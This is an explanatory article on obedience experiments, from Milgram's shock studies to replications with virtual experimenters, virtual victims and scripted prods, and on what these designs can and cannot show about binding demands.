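# Obedience to virtual, robotic and AI instruction-givers: when people treat a simulated authority's demand as binding

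## How does an obedience experiment with a virtual experimenter work?

In an obedience experiment, someone with authority tells a participant to continue a task that the participant would rather stop, usually because it seems to hurt another person. Psychologists use these experiments to learn how far people will go when instructed, and when they refuse. The American psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known ones at Yale University in the early 1960s, with a man in a technician's coat as the authority. Researchers have since used animated characters, robots, recorded voices and on-screen text as the authority. A virtual experimenter is an authority of this kind, which gives prepared instructions in place of a person in the room. The newer studies still mostly follow Milgram's procedure.

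### Milgram's procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment with three roles. A 31-year-old biology teacher with a stern, impassive manner played the experimenter, who gave the instructions. A mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant, trained by Milgram, played the learner. Only the person in the third role, the teacher, was a real participant. The 40 men who took this role, aged 20 to 50 and from the New Haven area, believed they had come to help with a study of memory. Each received $4.50, and the experimenter told him he could keep it whatever happened next.

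The participant and the accountant drew slips of paper for their roles, but both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the participant always became the teacher. The accountant, as the learner, was then strapped into a chair in an adjacent room with an electrode on his wrist. The participant sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The machine was a dummy, and the only real shock was a 45-volt sample that the participant felt on his own wrist before he began.

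The participant, called the "teacher", read out word pairs and then tested the learner on them. For every wrong answer he had to announce the voltage and give a shock, moving one switch higher each time. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers for each right one, so the voltage climbed quickly. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) proposes calling this role "examiner" instead, because the participant did no real teaching.

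The learner did not protest before 300 volts. At 300 he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315, and after that the participant heard nothing from him. The experimenter told the participant to wait five to ten seconds, count the silence as a wrong answer and go on. Milgram added the learner's demand for release at 150 volts in later versions, though some summaries, including Uzelac and Yang's in *Obedience to Authority*, place it in this first one.

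When a participant balked, the experimenter answered with a prod, a scripted line that tells a hesitating participant to continue. There were four, and he could use each one only if the one before it had failed:

1. "Please continue," or "Please go on."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

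If the participant still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. If the participant gave in but balked again later, the experimenter started again from the first prod. The experimenter also had two other scripted replies. If a participant worried about injury, he said that the shocks might be painful but did no permanent tissue damage. If a participant pointed out that the learner wanted to stop, he said that the participant had to go on until the learner knew all the word pairs, whether the learner liked it or not.

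Milgram scored each man by his break-off point, the step at which a participant refuses to go further. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the set-up predicted, on average, that about 1% of people would reach the last switch. Of the 40 men, 26 did. Five stopped after 300 volts, and the other nine between 315 and 375. Many of those who carried on sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their nails into their flesh.

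The break-off point is easy to record and compare across studies, but it measures only whether participants kept giving shocks, not whether they followed the rest of their instructions. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy used tapes of 136 of Milgram's sessions to check whether participants completed the five steps required for each shock, from reading the question to giving the right answer afterwards. Petrova (2026) reported in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that none of the fully obedient participants, who continued to 450 volts, followed the whole procedure throughout. On average they skipped or spoiled a step in 48.4% of their shock sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Participants who eventually quit did this less, in 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

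### Why later studies stop at 150 volts

Few psychologists today could put participants through that much distress. The usual solution, from Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University, is to stop the session early. In Milgram's later versions, at 150 volts the learner first asks out loud to be released. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, pooled eight of these versions and found that participants in every one were most likely to quit at that point. The learner's growing cries of pain had no such effect. In the version that Burger (2009) repeated in *Replicating Milgram*, 79% of the men who went past 150 volts had continued to the end. Burger therefore ended each session once the participant had heard the protest and either refused or prepared to continue.

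Burger added other safeguards, which Uzelac and Yang list. He screened out people who might react badly, cut the sample shock to 15 volts, and had a clinical psychologist run the sessions, who was told to stop at signs of excessive stress. He also told participants several times that they could leave and keep their money. In the condition that matched Milgram's, 70% of participants were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in the original, but the difference was not statistically significant. Burger concluded, in a report carried by Medical Xpress (2008), that the same situational factors still operate.

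The 150-volt figure records what people do at the learner's first request to stop, so it isn't directly comparable to Milgram's 26 out of 40, which counts people who reached 450 volts. In Milgram's study, 79% of those who went past 150 volts continued to the end. At that rate, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts. This estimate is a guess, because Burger's participants had passed a screening and had been told repeatedly that they were free to leave.

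### When a demand binds

A demand is binding if a participant follows it after showing a wish to stop, even though they are free to leave without penalty. A high break-off point is not enough on its own to show that the experimenter's words influenced the participant; that requires a binding demand.

Milgram's paper contains a clear case of someone obeying an experimenter against his own wishes. A businessman came into the laboratory smiling and confident, and within 20 minutes he was twitching and stuttering. He pressed his fist against his forehead and begged under his breath for it to stop, but he obeyed to the end.

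Another participant, whose session Gibson (2019) transcribed in *Obedience without orders*, took part in a harsher version with the learner in the same room. After 150 volts the learner refused to touch the plate that delivered the shocks, and the participant had to push his hand down onto it. Only 12 of 40 participants went to the end under these conditions. This man did so without objecting, and the experimenter never had to insist. Gibson counts him as obedient, and argues that obedience should mean submission to the requirements of an authority, whether or not anyone gives an order.

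That seems a sensible definition of obedience, but the man's behaviour is not evidence that the demand was binding. He may have thought the study worthwhile, cared little about the learner, or not believed in the shocks. Since he never showed a wish to stop, there was nothing for the demand to overcome. However, near the end he pressed the switch too feebly to set it off, and Gibson allows that this could have been quiet resistance. The number of binding demands a researcher finds will depend partly on which signs of reluctance they count.

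The demand therefore bound at most 26 men in this sense, the ones who reached 450 volts. Milgram says that some participants stayed calm throughout, and he does not report how many of the obedient men had first tried to stop.

The other half of the definition, the freedom to leave, is also less clear than it sounds. The experimenter could not punish anyone, and participants lost nothing by quitting, but he used the fourth prod to tell them they had no choice. Burger's study is a clearer test because participants were repeatedly reminded that they could leave, so those who continued were unlikely to think they had to.

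Orders also differ from advice and from rules. In a later book, which Gibson quotes, Milgram wrote that a command specifies an action and includes a demand that someone carry it out, while a request lacks the demand. Advice works by changing a person's mind. A driver who turns left because his navigation system is usually right about traffic now thinks left is the better way and feels no conflict, whereas the businessman in Milgram's laboratory still thought he should stop. Rules don't require anyone to give an order. Gibson points out that people obey the law every day without a police officer there to command them.

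Real utterances do not fit these categories so neatly. By Milgram's own definition, "Please continue" is only a request. Gibson argues that its force comes from the setting and the speaker, just as a remark about how warm a room is can get someone to open a window. Grammar is therefore a poor guide, and it is more useful to ask whether the participant tried to stop, heard an instruction, and then went on.

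### Building a virtual experimenter

Milgram's experimenter was already a man with a script. A virtual experimenter keeps the script and does without the man.

The designer first writes the experimenter's opening instructions, the prods in order, and replies to the objections participants are most likely to raise. An actor can record these lines once, or they can appear as text. Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), whose experiment Gibson describes, used written prods. Their participants had to pick negative words for groups of people in pictures. The pictures began with Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan, for whom negative words were easy to pick, and ended with happy families. Between pictures, each participant saw one of Milgram's four prods, the same one every time.

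The designer can give the instruction-giver a body by using a robot or an animated figure. Parsons, Gaggioli and Riva (2017), in *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*, describe the equipment for displaying animated figures. A head-mounted display blocks out the real room and redraws the scene as the wearer's head moves. A projection room creates a similar effect with images on the surfaces of a room-sized cube, and an ordinary monitor is enough for simpler work. They distinguish avatars, which a person controls in real time, from virtual agents, which a computer program controls.

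Each line also has to come at the right moment. A program can time the lines by a fixed rule, such as playing the first prod when the participant has pressed nothing for ten seconds. Alternatively, a hidden person can watch, listen and press a button for each line, while participants believe the machine is autonomous. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz set-up. A hidden operator can tell a sigh from a refusal far better than a timer can. But an operator's performance varies from day to day, and two operators may disagree about what counts as balking, so this set-up brings back some human variation.

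Researchers use a virtual experimenter so that every participant hears the same words in the same tone. Milgram wanted this consistency too, but Gibson reports that on the tapes Milgram's experimenter often strayed from the prods and tried to persuade participants to continue. Parsons and colleagues stress that with an animated figure, a researcher can also change one social cue at a time while keeping everything else the same, which no actor can quite do. Software can also hold back the next question until the participant has finished the current step, which would prevent some of the skipping that Kaposi and Sumeghy found.

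A fixed script has no line for an unforeseen objection, or even for a simple question. When the man in Gibson's transcript reached 450 volts, he asked whether he should start again from the beginning, and the experimenter told him to keep using the last switch. A machine with only the four prods would have said "Please continue", which does not answer him. Mismatched replies like this can also act as demand characteristics, cues from which participants infer what is expected of them or that the harm is not real.

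Limiting a virtual experimenter to recorded lines may matter less than it seems. Kaposi, in *Please continue*, reports on tapes of 140 sessions in which the experimenter said "Please continue" nearly three times as often as all the other prods together. In one session, a participant who has just given 405 volts asks whether the learner is all right. The experimenter says only "Please continue", which a recording could have said, and she moves on to 420. Kaposi found that when the experimenter improvised arguments instead, participants tended to walk out at once. The experimenter had most reason to argue with people who were about to leave anyway, so this does not prove that arguing backfires, but it does suggest that the experimenter's freedom to improvise was not what made Milgram's participants continue.

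### What each design can show

Studies differ in which roles they simulate, meaning that no living person plays them. Milgram's learner was acting, but the participant had met him and had no doubt that he existed. In the virtual-reality study by Slater and colleagues (2006), which Uzelac and Yang summarise, the learner was a computer character whom participants either saw and heard or knew only through text.

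| What is simulated | Who or what gives the instruction | Who seems to suffer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A person | A person, who is acting | Milgram's 1963 experiment; Burger's replication |
| The victim | A person | A computer character | Slater and colleagues' virtual learner |
| The authority | A character, robot, voice or text | A person, or nobody if the task is merely distasteful | Haslam, Reicher and Birney's written prods |
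| Both | A character, robot, voice or text | A computer character | An animated experimenter who orders shocks for an animated learner |

When a machine replaces the experimenter, some human authority remains. Participants in a university study know that researchers wrote the text on the screen, and Gibson argues that even in Milgram's laboratory the authority lay in the whole institution, not just in the experimenter. A virtual experimenter may therefore get much of its authority from the people behind it.

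No single row of the table shows what authority adds, either. Suppose 60% of participants obey an animated experimenter to the end. Some may have gone on because each step was small, or because they had agreed to help and wanted to finish. To isolate the instruction-giver's effect, a researcher needs an authority manipulation, a change to the instruction-giver (status, institution, presence, human or machine) while the task stays the same. Slater and colleagues varied how much participants saw and heard of the learner, so their comparison is evidence of the victim's effect on obedience and provides little information about authority.

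According to The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, the most important factor across 21 of Milgram's conditions was whether the experimenter directed the teacher to keep raising the voltage. Very few teachers went to the maximum when they could choose the level themselves. This shows that the instruction matters, but not whether it matters who gives it. Petrova (2026) reported on a recent replication that varied the person in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*. Participants were just as likely to follow harmful orders from a woman as from a man.

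The equivalent test for a virtual experimenter would have a person and a machine deliver identical lines to two separate groups doing the same task. If the person gets more obedience, the difference is a fair measure of what a human presence adds. Equal obedience would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that people treat the machine's demand as being as binding as a person's, or that they would have continued the task whoever was speaking. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a third group that is not told to continue.

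## Do people take an order seriously when they know the victim is simulated?

When the learner is a computer character, researchers can run Milgram's procedure to the last switch, because nobody gets hurt and the participants know it. But that knowledge could also make the results worthless, because someone who keeps shocking the character may be obeying the experimenter or may simply see no reason to stop.

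### A virtual learner who objects

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) were more interested in whether people would respond to a virtual victim as if she were real than in obedience. Their 34 participants, staff and students at University College London, sat one at a time in a projection room, at a desk with a physical shock machine on it. Through a window they saw a virtual woman of about 30. According to the instructions, she had learned a list of word pairs, and the researchers wanted to see whether discomfort would help her remember them. No participant questioned this explanation, although it makes little sense for a computer character.

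The woman answered 20 of 32 questions wrong, and each wrong answer called for a stronger shock. Twenty-three participants could see and hear her throughout. She showed growing discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this, and slumped forward at the second-to-last shock. The other 11 met her for only a few seconds before the window closed, after which her answers appeared as text and she never protested.

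The experimenter was a real man who sat beside the participant and slightly behind. When the woman objected, many participants turned to him and asked what to do. He said it was best for the experiment if they continued, but he began and ended his reply by telling them they could stop whenever they wanted. He was firmer at the 11th question, when she shouted for the experiment to stop instead of answering. He reminded participants that failing to answer counted as a wrong answer. She angrily told them not to listen to him, but they all gave the shock straight away.

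Everyone in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Of the 23 who could see and hear the woman, six stopped early, three of them just before the last shock, when she already appeared unconscious. Six withdrawals was unusual for these researchers, who had been running virtual-reality experiments since the early 1990s. Of the hundreds of people who had taken part, only about five had ever withdrawn, all because of simulator sickness.

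The count of six depends on some judgement calls. The researchers excluded another person who stopped after five shocks, without explaining why. They also excluded a woman who knew about Milgram's experiment and had decided before her session began that she would quit.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had ever wanted to stop before the end. One person in the text group said yes, compared with 12 of the 23 in the other group. Those 12 include the six who quit, so six people wanted to stop but continued to the end. Those who continued come closest in this study to treating the demand as binding. However, they reported the wish only afterwards, and the paper does not record how many voiced it at the time. Five of the 12 also said they knew Milgram's experiment well, so they may have known what a decent person ought to feel in that situation, although knowing the experiment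 made no significant difference in the analysis.

Participants' behavior near the end is harder to explain away. At the 28th question the woman stared and said nothing. Those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before saying "Incorrect", compared with 7 seconds in the text group, though they had no practical reason to give a computer program more time. One of them waited 78 seconds, and eight read the question out again, which nobody in the text group did.

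The two groups differed in too many ways to tell what caused this. The text group saw no face, heard no voice and received no protests, and Slater and colleagues acknowledge that written protests might have changed the result. Just seeing the woman may be enough to make some people uneasy. When they tried a version on three people in which she was visible but showed no discomfort, one of the three still saw signs of it and felt uneasy about continuing.

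Dambrun and Vatiné (2010), in *Reopening the study of extreme social behaviors*, also compared a hidden victim with a visible one, in an immersive video environment. Participants obeyed more when the victim was hidden, about as much as Milgram's participants had. The researchers varied the victim's ethnicity too, and participants reported less anxiety and distress when he was North African than when he shared their origin. His ethnicity should have made no difference if they had been thinking only that nobody was getting hurt.

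### Giving the answer away

Two of Slater's participants admitted stressing the correct word when they read out the options, to help the woman avoid a shock. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) measured this behaviour in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*. Forty male students from a London university read words to a virtual male student in a sweatshirt with the university's insignia. The correct word appeared in capitals on the wall behind him, and the researchers recorded how much louder each participant said it than the other words.

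Capital letters alone might make people raise their voices, so another 20 men later read the same lists in the same virtual room without the learner. They said the correct word about 3.9 decibels louder. The men who faced the learner added roughly another 1.9 decibels in one condition and 3.3 in the other. The researchers put the probability that these increases were real at 90% and 99%. They describe the extra loudness as an attempt to cheat, possibly an unconscious one, in Microsoft's *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?*, an account for general readers.

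Concern for the learner is a plausible explanation, but the control group can't establish it. Those 20 men read to an empty room, and most people speak with more expression when someone is listening. They were also about five years older on average. A better control group would read to the learner in the same room without giving shocks.

To create the two conditions, half the participants listed three good things about science, three things they had in common with scientists and three policies that would help scientists before the session. The other half did the same for students in London. The first group identified more with science as a result. They also seemed to care more about the learner on two measures, since they probably put more emphasis on the right answer and waited longer before the last two shocks. But their reported stress rose by 15.8 points on a questionnaire about bodily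 sensations, compared with 28.7 in the student group.

Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues suggest that helping the learner relieved participants' stress, because a participant who has practically given the answer away can blame the learner for still getting it wrong. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data and call it tentative.

The experimenter in this study was again a living person in the room, and she put less pressure on participants than Milgram's had. The researchers had told participants several times, in writing and aloud, that they could leave without losing anything. If someone hesitated, she used only Milgram's first prod, "Please continue." If they still seemed reluctant, she asked whether they would like to quit, and ended the session if they said yes. Six of the 40 quit, four of them from the student group.

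The researchers conclude that Milgram's explanation, the agentic state, is wrong. In that state, a person sees himself as the authority's instrument and stops feeling responsible. The researchers' evidence counts against one part of this explanation, the idea that obedient people lose sight of the victim, but is much less relevant to responsibility. Dambrun and Vatiné found that their more obedient participants shifted responsibility onto the experimenter and the victim, which fits Milgram's account fairly well.

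### Three virtual men give the orders

Neyret, Navarro and colleagues (2020) replaced both the experimenter and the victim with virtual characters in *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*. Sixty men put on a headset and entered a virtual bar. Forty sat among a group of virtual men who harassed a woman at another table, then went through the same scene again, 20 as another man in the group and 20 in the woman's body. The remaining 20 saw only an empty bar.

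A week later, three of the virtual men reappeared in white coats and told each participant to shock a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake. After the ninth shock she shouted to be let out. One of the men told the participant to ignore her, saying that she had accepted the conditions and that women always exaggerate. If the participant continued, another said that they had started the process and would finish it. None of the men mentioned a right to leave. Participants could stop the session at any time by calling the name of the real experimenter, who was watching.

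Eighteen of the 60 stopped at exactly nine shocks. Almost everyone who got well past that point continued to at least the last few. Packer found the same drop-off in Milgram's data at the learner's first request for release, and it is striking that it also occurs with a simulated victim. But the first sexist remark came right after the victim's first protest, so some of the 18 may have been reacting to the men rather than to her protest.

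Of the participants who had earlier gone through the harassment in the bar twice as men, 14 of 20 gave more than 12 shocks, compared with 10 of 20 who had seen the empty bar and 7 of 20 who had been the woman. Neyret and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that being the woman made men more likely to stop early than being a man twice did. When either group was compared with the empty-bar group, the probability of an effect was only about 80%. So the two experiences probably had different effects, but it is less clear whether one made participants kinder or the other made them harsher.

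The Barcelona study comes closer to manipulating authority than the other three studies. Slater's team and Dambrun and Vatiné changed the victim, and Gonzalez-Franco's team changed how participants felt about science. In Barcelona, the men in white coats looked the same and used the same script for everyone, but a third of the participants had already been the target of their behaviour. Neyret and colleagues think the men lost their legitimacy as a result, meaning that these participants no longer believed the men were entitled to give such instructions. The experience may equally have made participants sympathise with the woman in the chair, and the design can't separate the two explanations. No group took instructions from a human experimenter, so the study can't show whether virtual men have less authority than real ones.

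### Did Milgram's participants believe in the shocks?

Participants in these studies know the shocks are fake. This makes the studies weaker than Milgram's experiment only if his own participants thought the shocks were real.

In 1968 the psychiatrist Martin Orne and his colleague Charles Holland argued that people come to a laboratory trusting that nobody there will let them do serious harm. In Milgram's laboratory, the experimenter sat by calmly while the learner cried out in pain. The experimenter could also have pressed the switches himself, so it was not obvious why he needed a volunteer. From cues like these, known as demand characteristics, a participant could infer that the learner was safe, or that the experiment was really about him. He might then have continued because he trusted the laboratory, without feeling any conflict between his conscience and the order.

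Slater and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that their own participants may have continued out of politeness or respect for expertise. They reply that the reason doesn't really matter, because people still carried out an unpleasant task they had no need to finish. That is a fair reply if the question is whether virtual reality can produce compliance. But the reason matters a great deal when judging whether a demand was binding, because a participant who takes the experimenter's calm as evidence that all is well may no longer want to stop.

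*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) revisited an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. Murata compared participants who said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks with those who had not. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, the full believers gave lower shocks on average. If belief made no difference, they would do so in at least 18 variations about once in 190 tries. Perry told PsyPost that textbook writers should significantly revise how they present the research.

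The pattern is probably real. Doubt may have made people willing to continue, or people who had continued may have preferred to remember having doubts rather than admit that they had been willing to torture a stranger. Participants reported their belief only after the session, so the data don't show which came first. Even if those who continued believed less on average, many of those who went to 450 volts may have fully believed.

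The same problem affects Neyret's study. Participants who stopped early found the shock session much more plausible than those who continued, and the researchers suggest that people continued because it felt unreal. But participants filled in the questionnaire afterwards, and one item asked how far they had behaved as if the situation were real. Someone who had just refused to shock a virtual woman would find it hard to answer "not at all". To find out whether belief causes refusal, researchers would have to make the scene more convincing for one group than for another, or ask about belief before the first protest.

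Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz also found evidence of doubt in interviews from Milgram's archive, which recorded what many participants said immediately after their sessions. According to the British Psychological Society, they found that most were sceptical about the harm. But a participant could believe that every shock was real and still deny that he had harmed anyone, if he accepted the experimenter's assurance that there was no permanent damage.

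In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) defend Milgram against the charge that his participants saw through the deception. They argue that disbelief can't easily explain behavior in the original experiments and their many replications, and that it fits poorly with what participants said. Milgram himself thought it didn't matter whether participants believed the shocks were real. Nestar Russell quotes an undated note in which Milgram imagined paying volunteers $100 to receive real shocks of up to 450 volts, after telling them exactly what to expect. He guessed that this would make "little or no difference" to the results.

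Milgram's participants most likely varied in how far they believed the victim was being hurt, with many unsure. If so, his experiment differs less from the virtual reality ones than it seems to. Many of his participants suspected that the victim was unharmed, while those in virtual reality knew it, but people in both carried on with something that upset them.

### What a racing heart can show

Researchers measure bodily stress partly because it is harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire. Slater and colleagues recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly. Skin conductance around the moment of the shock was higher in participants who could see and hear the woman. This difference appeared for the later shocks but not for the early ones, when she showed little distress.

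Heart rates followed a similar pattern. In the group that saw and heard her, the average rose from 70.2 beats per minute at rest to 74.4 at the start of the questions and 78.0 at the end. In the text group, it rose from 77.7 to 82.0, then fell to 78.7. Giving the test was evidently a little stressful, but people got used to it when nobody was protesting. Both groups made the same movements and heard the same buzz with each shock, so neither the movements nor the buzz can explain the difference.

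These measurements are good evidence that participants reacted to the woman, but they can't show that participants believed she was real. Slater and colleagues admit that a distressing film might have produced the same bodily responses, and they rely on the long waits and repeated questions to argue that there was more to the reaction. A person's pulse also can't show what caused the stress, which might be the woman's pain, the embarrassment of letting down a professor, or just being shouted at.

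Low stress is just as hard to interpret. In Neyret's study, the men who had twice been part of the harassing group had lower heart rates during the shock session than those who had seen the empty bar, after adjusting for resting heart rate. Neyret and colleagues suggest that these men felt at one with the virtual experimenters, and that their own calm then made the session seem unreal. But they may just have been used to the characters, whom they had met twice before and the empty-bar group had never met. Men who had been in the woman's place had also sat through two scenes, and their heart rates were probably a little lower too, which fits this explanation.

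Slater's participants knew for certain that nobody was in pain, and they became stressed anyway. This undermines the common argument that the sweating and trembling in Milgram's laboratory prove that people believed in the shocks. Distress may still be evidence of belief when it is strong enough, and a rise in heart rate of eight beats per minute is much milder than a man digging his nails into his flesh.

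### From a simulated victim to a real one

Completion rates from virtual reality are a poor guide to how many people would hurt a real person. Seventeen of the 23 participants who could see the learner in Slater's study gave every shock, as did 34 of the 40 in Gonzalez-Franco's, both higher rates than Milgram's 26 out of 40. But the virtual reality participants had good reason to continue because they knew the shocks harmed no one. One of Slater's participants told the researchers that she had to keep reminding herself of this.

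The people who stopped are more informative than those who continued, because they stopped even though they could have excused continuing by saying the victim wasn't real. But their number isn't a minimum for how many would refuse in real life. Participants could leave easily and were politely reminded of their rights, so some who stopped might have continued with a real victim if an experimenter had insisted that they had no choice.

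Comparisons between groups are more reliable. If everyone knows that the victim is simulated, that knowledge alone can't explain why one group goes further than another. Hiding the victim also shifts obedience in the same direction with a computer character, with immersive video and in Milgram's own experiments, which is some evidence that the method measures a real effect. By the same logic, varying the authority while keeping the victim simulated would be a fair test of the authority's influence.

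Such a test could easily fail if the victim protests too little. All 11 people in Slater's text group went to the end. If a weak authority already gets everyone to finish, a stronger one can't increase obedience, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that authority makes no difference. The victim has to protest enough that some people finish and others stop, as in Neyret's study, where the men who had seen only the empty bar split evenly, ten and ten. Authority may also matter more when the harm is real, because people then resist more, and no study with a simulated victim can rule this out.

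In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) tried a different compromise. They had 14 professional actors develop characters with a director and then face Milgram's procedure in character, up to the maximum shock, without knowing everything about the situation in advance. This puts human beings and a real setting back into the experiment, but the actors' decisions may reflect what they think their characters would do.

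More realistic graphics would not remove the difficulty. Participants can give shocks to a virtual victim with a fairly clear conscience because they can tell that she is virtual. Slater and colleagues point out that if participants could no longer tell, the ethical problem with Milgram's experiments would return. Part of that problem remains even with a virtual victim. Neyret and colleagues had not expected the men who relived the harassment as harassers to give so many more shocks, and they asked all 20 of these men to come back and experience the scene as the woman, which five did.

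## Which scripted words make people continue?

Milgram's four prods grow more forceful, but they also differ in kind. The first, "Please continue", is a request. In the second, the experimenter gives a thin reason, that the experiment requires the participant to continue. In the third, he says that continuing is essential but doesn't explain why. The fourth is an order in which he tells participants that they have no choice. This order seems never to have worked in the laboratory, although it should work best if people continue because an authority commands them to.

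In *Nothing by mere authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney checked this way of sorting the prods with 25 people who took no other part in their study. Most called the first prod a request (88%) and the fourth an order (76%). They agreed less about the second, which 44% called a reference to the needs of science, and the third, on which they split fairly evenly between that label and an order.

### The order nobody followed

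Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) reexamined what participants had said in Burger's shortened replication, where the experimenter used Milgram's prods word for word. Haslam and colleagues report that 64% of the participants who heard the first prod continued, as did 46% of those who heard the second, 10% of those who heard the third and none of those who heard the fourth. Some of Milgram's own participants had responded to the fourth prod with scorn, including one who replied, "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America."

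Jarrett (2011), in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies*, reports that this pattern made Burger's team doubt that the experiments are about obedience at all. The team also compared participants' remarks with how far they went. Those who spoke of being responsible for their own actions were the least likely to go past 150 volts. Those who voiced concern for the learner needed more prods but were just as likely to continue.

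The figures for the prods are hard to compare because the prods always came in the same sequence. If 100 participants balk once each, Burger's percentages imply that about 64 continue at the first prod, 17 at the second and 2 at the third, which leaves 17 to hear the fourth, which is an order. These 17 are the most determined people in the group, and they have just refused the same man three times.

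Selection alone could produce this kind of decline. Suppose that six in ten hesitating participants will continue if the experimenter says anything, while the other four have decided to stop. His first prod will get 60% to continue whatever its wording, and every later prod will fail. If he began with "You have no other choice", that command would look like the most persuasive of the four prods. Haslam and colleagues add that by the fourth prod people may be tired of being prodded, or committed to the refusals they have already given.

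### One prod per person

To separate the effect of a prod's wording from that of its place in the sequence, Haslam and colleagues gave each participant in the online picture task only one prod. They recruited 100 unpaid volunteers through the University of Exeter, 25 for each prod, and told them the study would help neuroscientists understand how people associate words with images. Another 151 people had rated the photographs beforehand so that the researchers could arrange the 30 groups to become more pleasant in even steps. Participants chose each word from five insults, including "stupid", "lazy" and "cruel". Two buttons below the prod let them continue or stop.

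| Prod | Continued after hearing it in Burger's replication | Reached the last picture online | Average last picture online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please continue | 64% | 24% | 21.7 |
| The experiment requires that you continue | 46% | 64% | 26.9 |
| It is absolutely essential that you continue | 10% | 56% | 23.0 |
| You have no other choice, you must go on | 0% | 44% | 19.5 |

People who saw the appeal to the experiment got significantly further than those who saw either the request or the order. They also reached the last picture significantly more often than those who saw the request, but their 20-point lead over the order group on this measure could be chance. Haslam and colleagues conclude that people don't naturally obey orders, and that they keep going because they want to advance a cause they identify with.

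The results support the claim about causes better than the claim about orders. When the order no longer came last, it no longer failed completely. Of the 25 people who repeatedly read that they had no choice, 11 went through all the pictures, compared with 6 of the 25 who read "Please continue". Across the four prods, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a line resembled an order and whether people reached the end. More order-like lines were weakly associated with stopping earlier and with skipping the questionnaire that followed.

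By a rough calculation from the averages in the table, the 14 people who quit under the order did so, on average, at about the 11th picture, when the photographs still showed soldiers and gangs. The 19 who quit under "Please continue" lasted until about the 19th, by which time they were insulting fast-food workers. Many people in the order group probably left before the task had become very unpleasant. They may have been annoyed to read that they had no choice on a web page with a button marked "Click to Stop".

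The main limit of this study is how mild the harm was. Choosing a rude word for a photograph of nurses hurts nobody, and Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that their task had no equivalent of Milgram's learner, whose voice urges the participant to stop. A slightly better reason may keep a volunteer clicking through pictures but have little effect when a man is shouting to be let out. The text also appeared after every picture, whether or not the participant had hesitated, unlike Milgram's prods, which were responses to hesitation.

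The study compared 100 people but only four sentences, so it can't separate the effect of a type of prod from the quirks of the one sentence representing it, such as the fourth prod being plainly false. Raters also saw the second prod most often as a justification, and the two ratings rose and fell together exactly. The experiment therefore can't show whether people respond to science in particular or to being given any reason at all. The sample was also narrow: 79 participants were women, and all were White British, a condition of the ethics committee's approval.

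"Please continue" had the weakest result, which is hard to reconcile with the tapes of Milgram's sessions. Kaposi found that this prod almost always got participants to go on. But on the tapes it was usually the first reply to a participant's first doubts, and it came from a man who sat in the room waiting for them to resume. A line of text has neither advantage, so wording may matter more when no experimenter is in the room.

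### A demand and a reminder of free choice

Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, gave participants a more serious reason to object. People came one at a time to a laboratory at the University of Würzburg for a study of "what destruction feels like". The experimenter told them to grind coffee beans in an electric grinder, then a paper crane, and then seven live flour beetles, one after another. A false bottom in the grinder kept the beetles safe. When the researchers questioned participants after a second experiment, none had suspected this, and some wanted to see for themselves that the beetles were alive.

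For half the participants, the experimenter gave the instruction. If they objected, he said, "Follow my instructions. I am responsible." If they objected again, he explained the purpose of the study and said it was therefore necessary to proceed. With the other half, he used almost the same words but added that the decision was theirs.

In the first experiment, 22 of the 23 people who got the demand put all the beetles through the grinder, compared with 7 of the 22 who got a reminder that the choice was theirs. In the second, the figures were 22 of 31 and 11 of 30. Participants in the second experiment were also told to grind beetles that were already dead, and nearly everyone in both groups did, so those who had refused earlier were refusing to kill.

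People who complied reported less pleasure and more arousal after the live beetles than after the other objects, and rated themselves more responsible for the beetles than for the beans. They gave these ratings after pressing the button, so their answers may reflect regret as much as conflict at the moment of decision. Their skin conductance rose between the instruction and the end of the task and kept rising, while that of people who refused stayed level.

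Whether people objected before they complied matters more for the question of when a demand binds. The experimenter gave up only after a participant had refused both prods, so anyone who heard no prod must have complied without objecting. In the two demand groups combined, 38 of the 44 people who complied did so without a prod. Another 16 people objected, and only 6 of them then killed the beetles. In the two groups with the reminder, 42 people objected and 8 of them then complied. These numbers are too small to show that one set of prods overcame objections better than the other. The large difference between the groups was in how many people objected at all.

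Most of the effect therefore comes from the opening instruction. Götz and colleagues interpret the result as showing that a reminder of free choice reduces obedience. The result fits equally well with the demand having increased compliance, because no group got a plain request without the demand or the reminder. The reminder may also have hinted that the experimenter expected some people to refuse.

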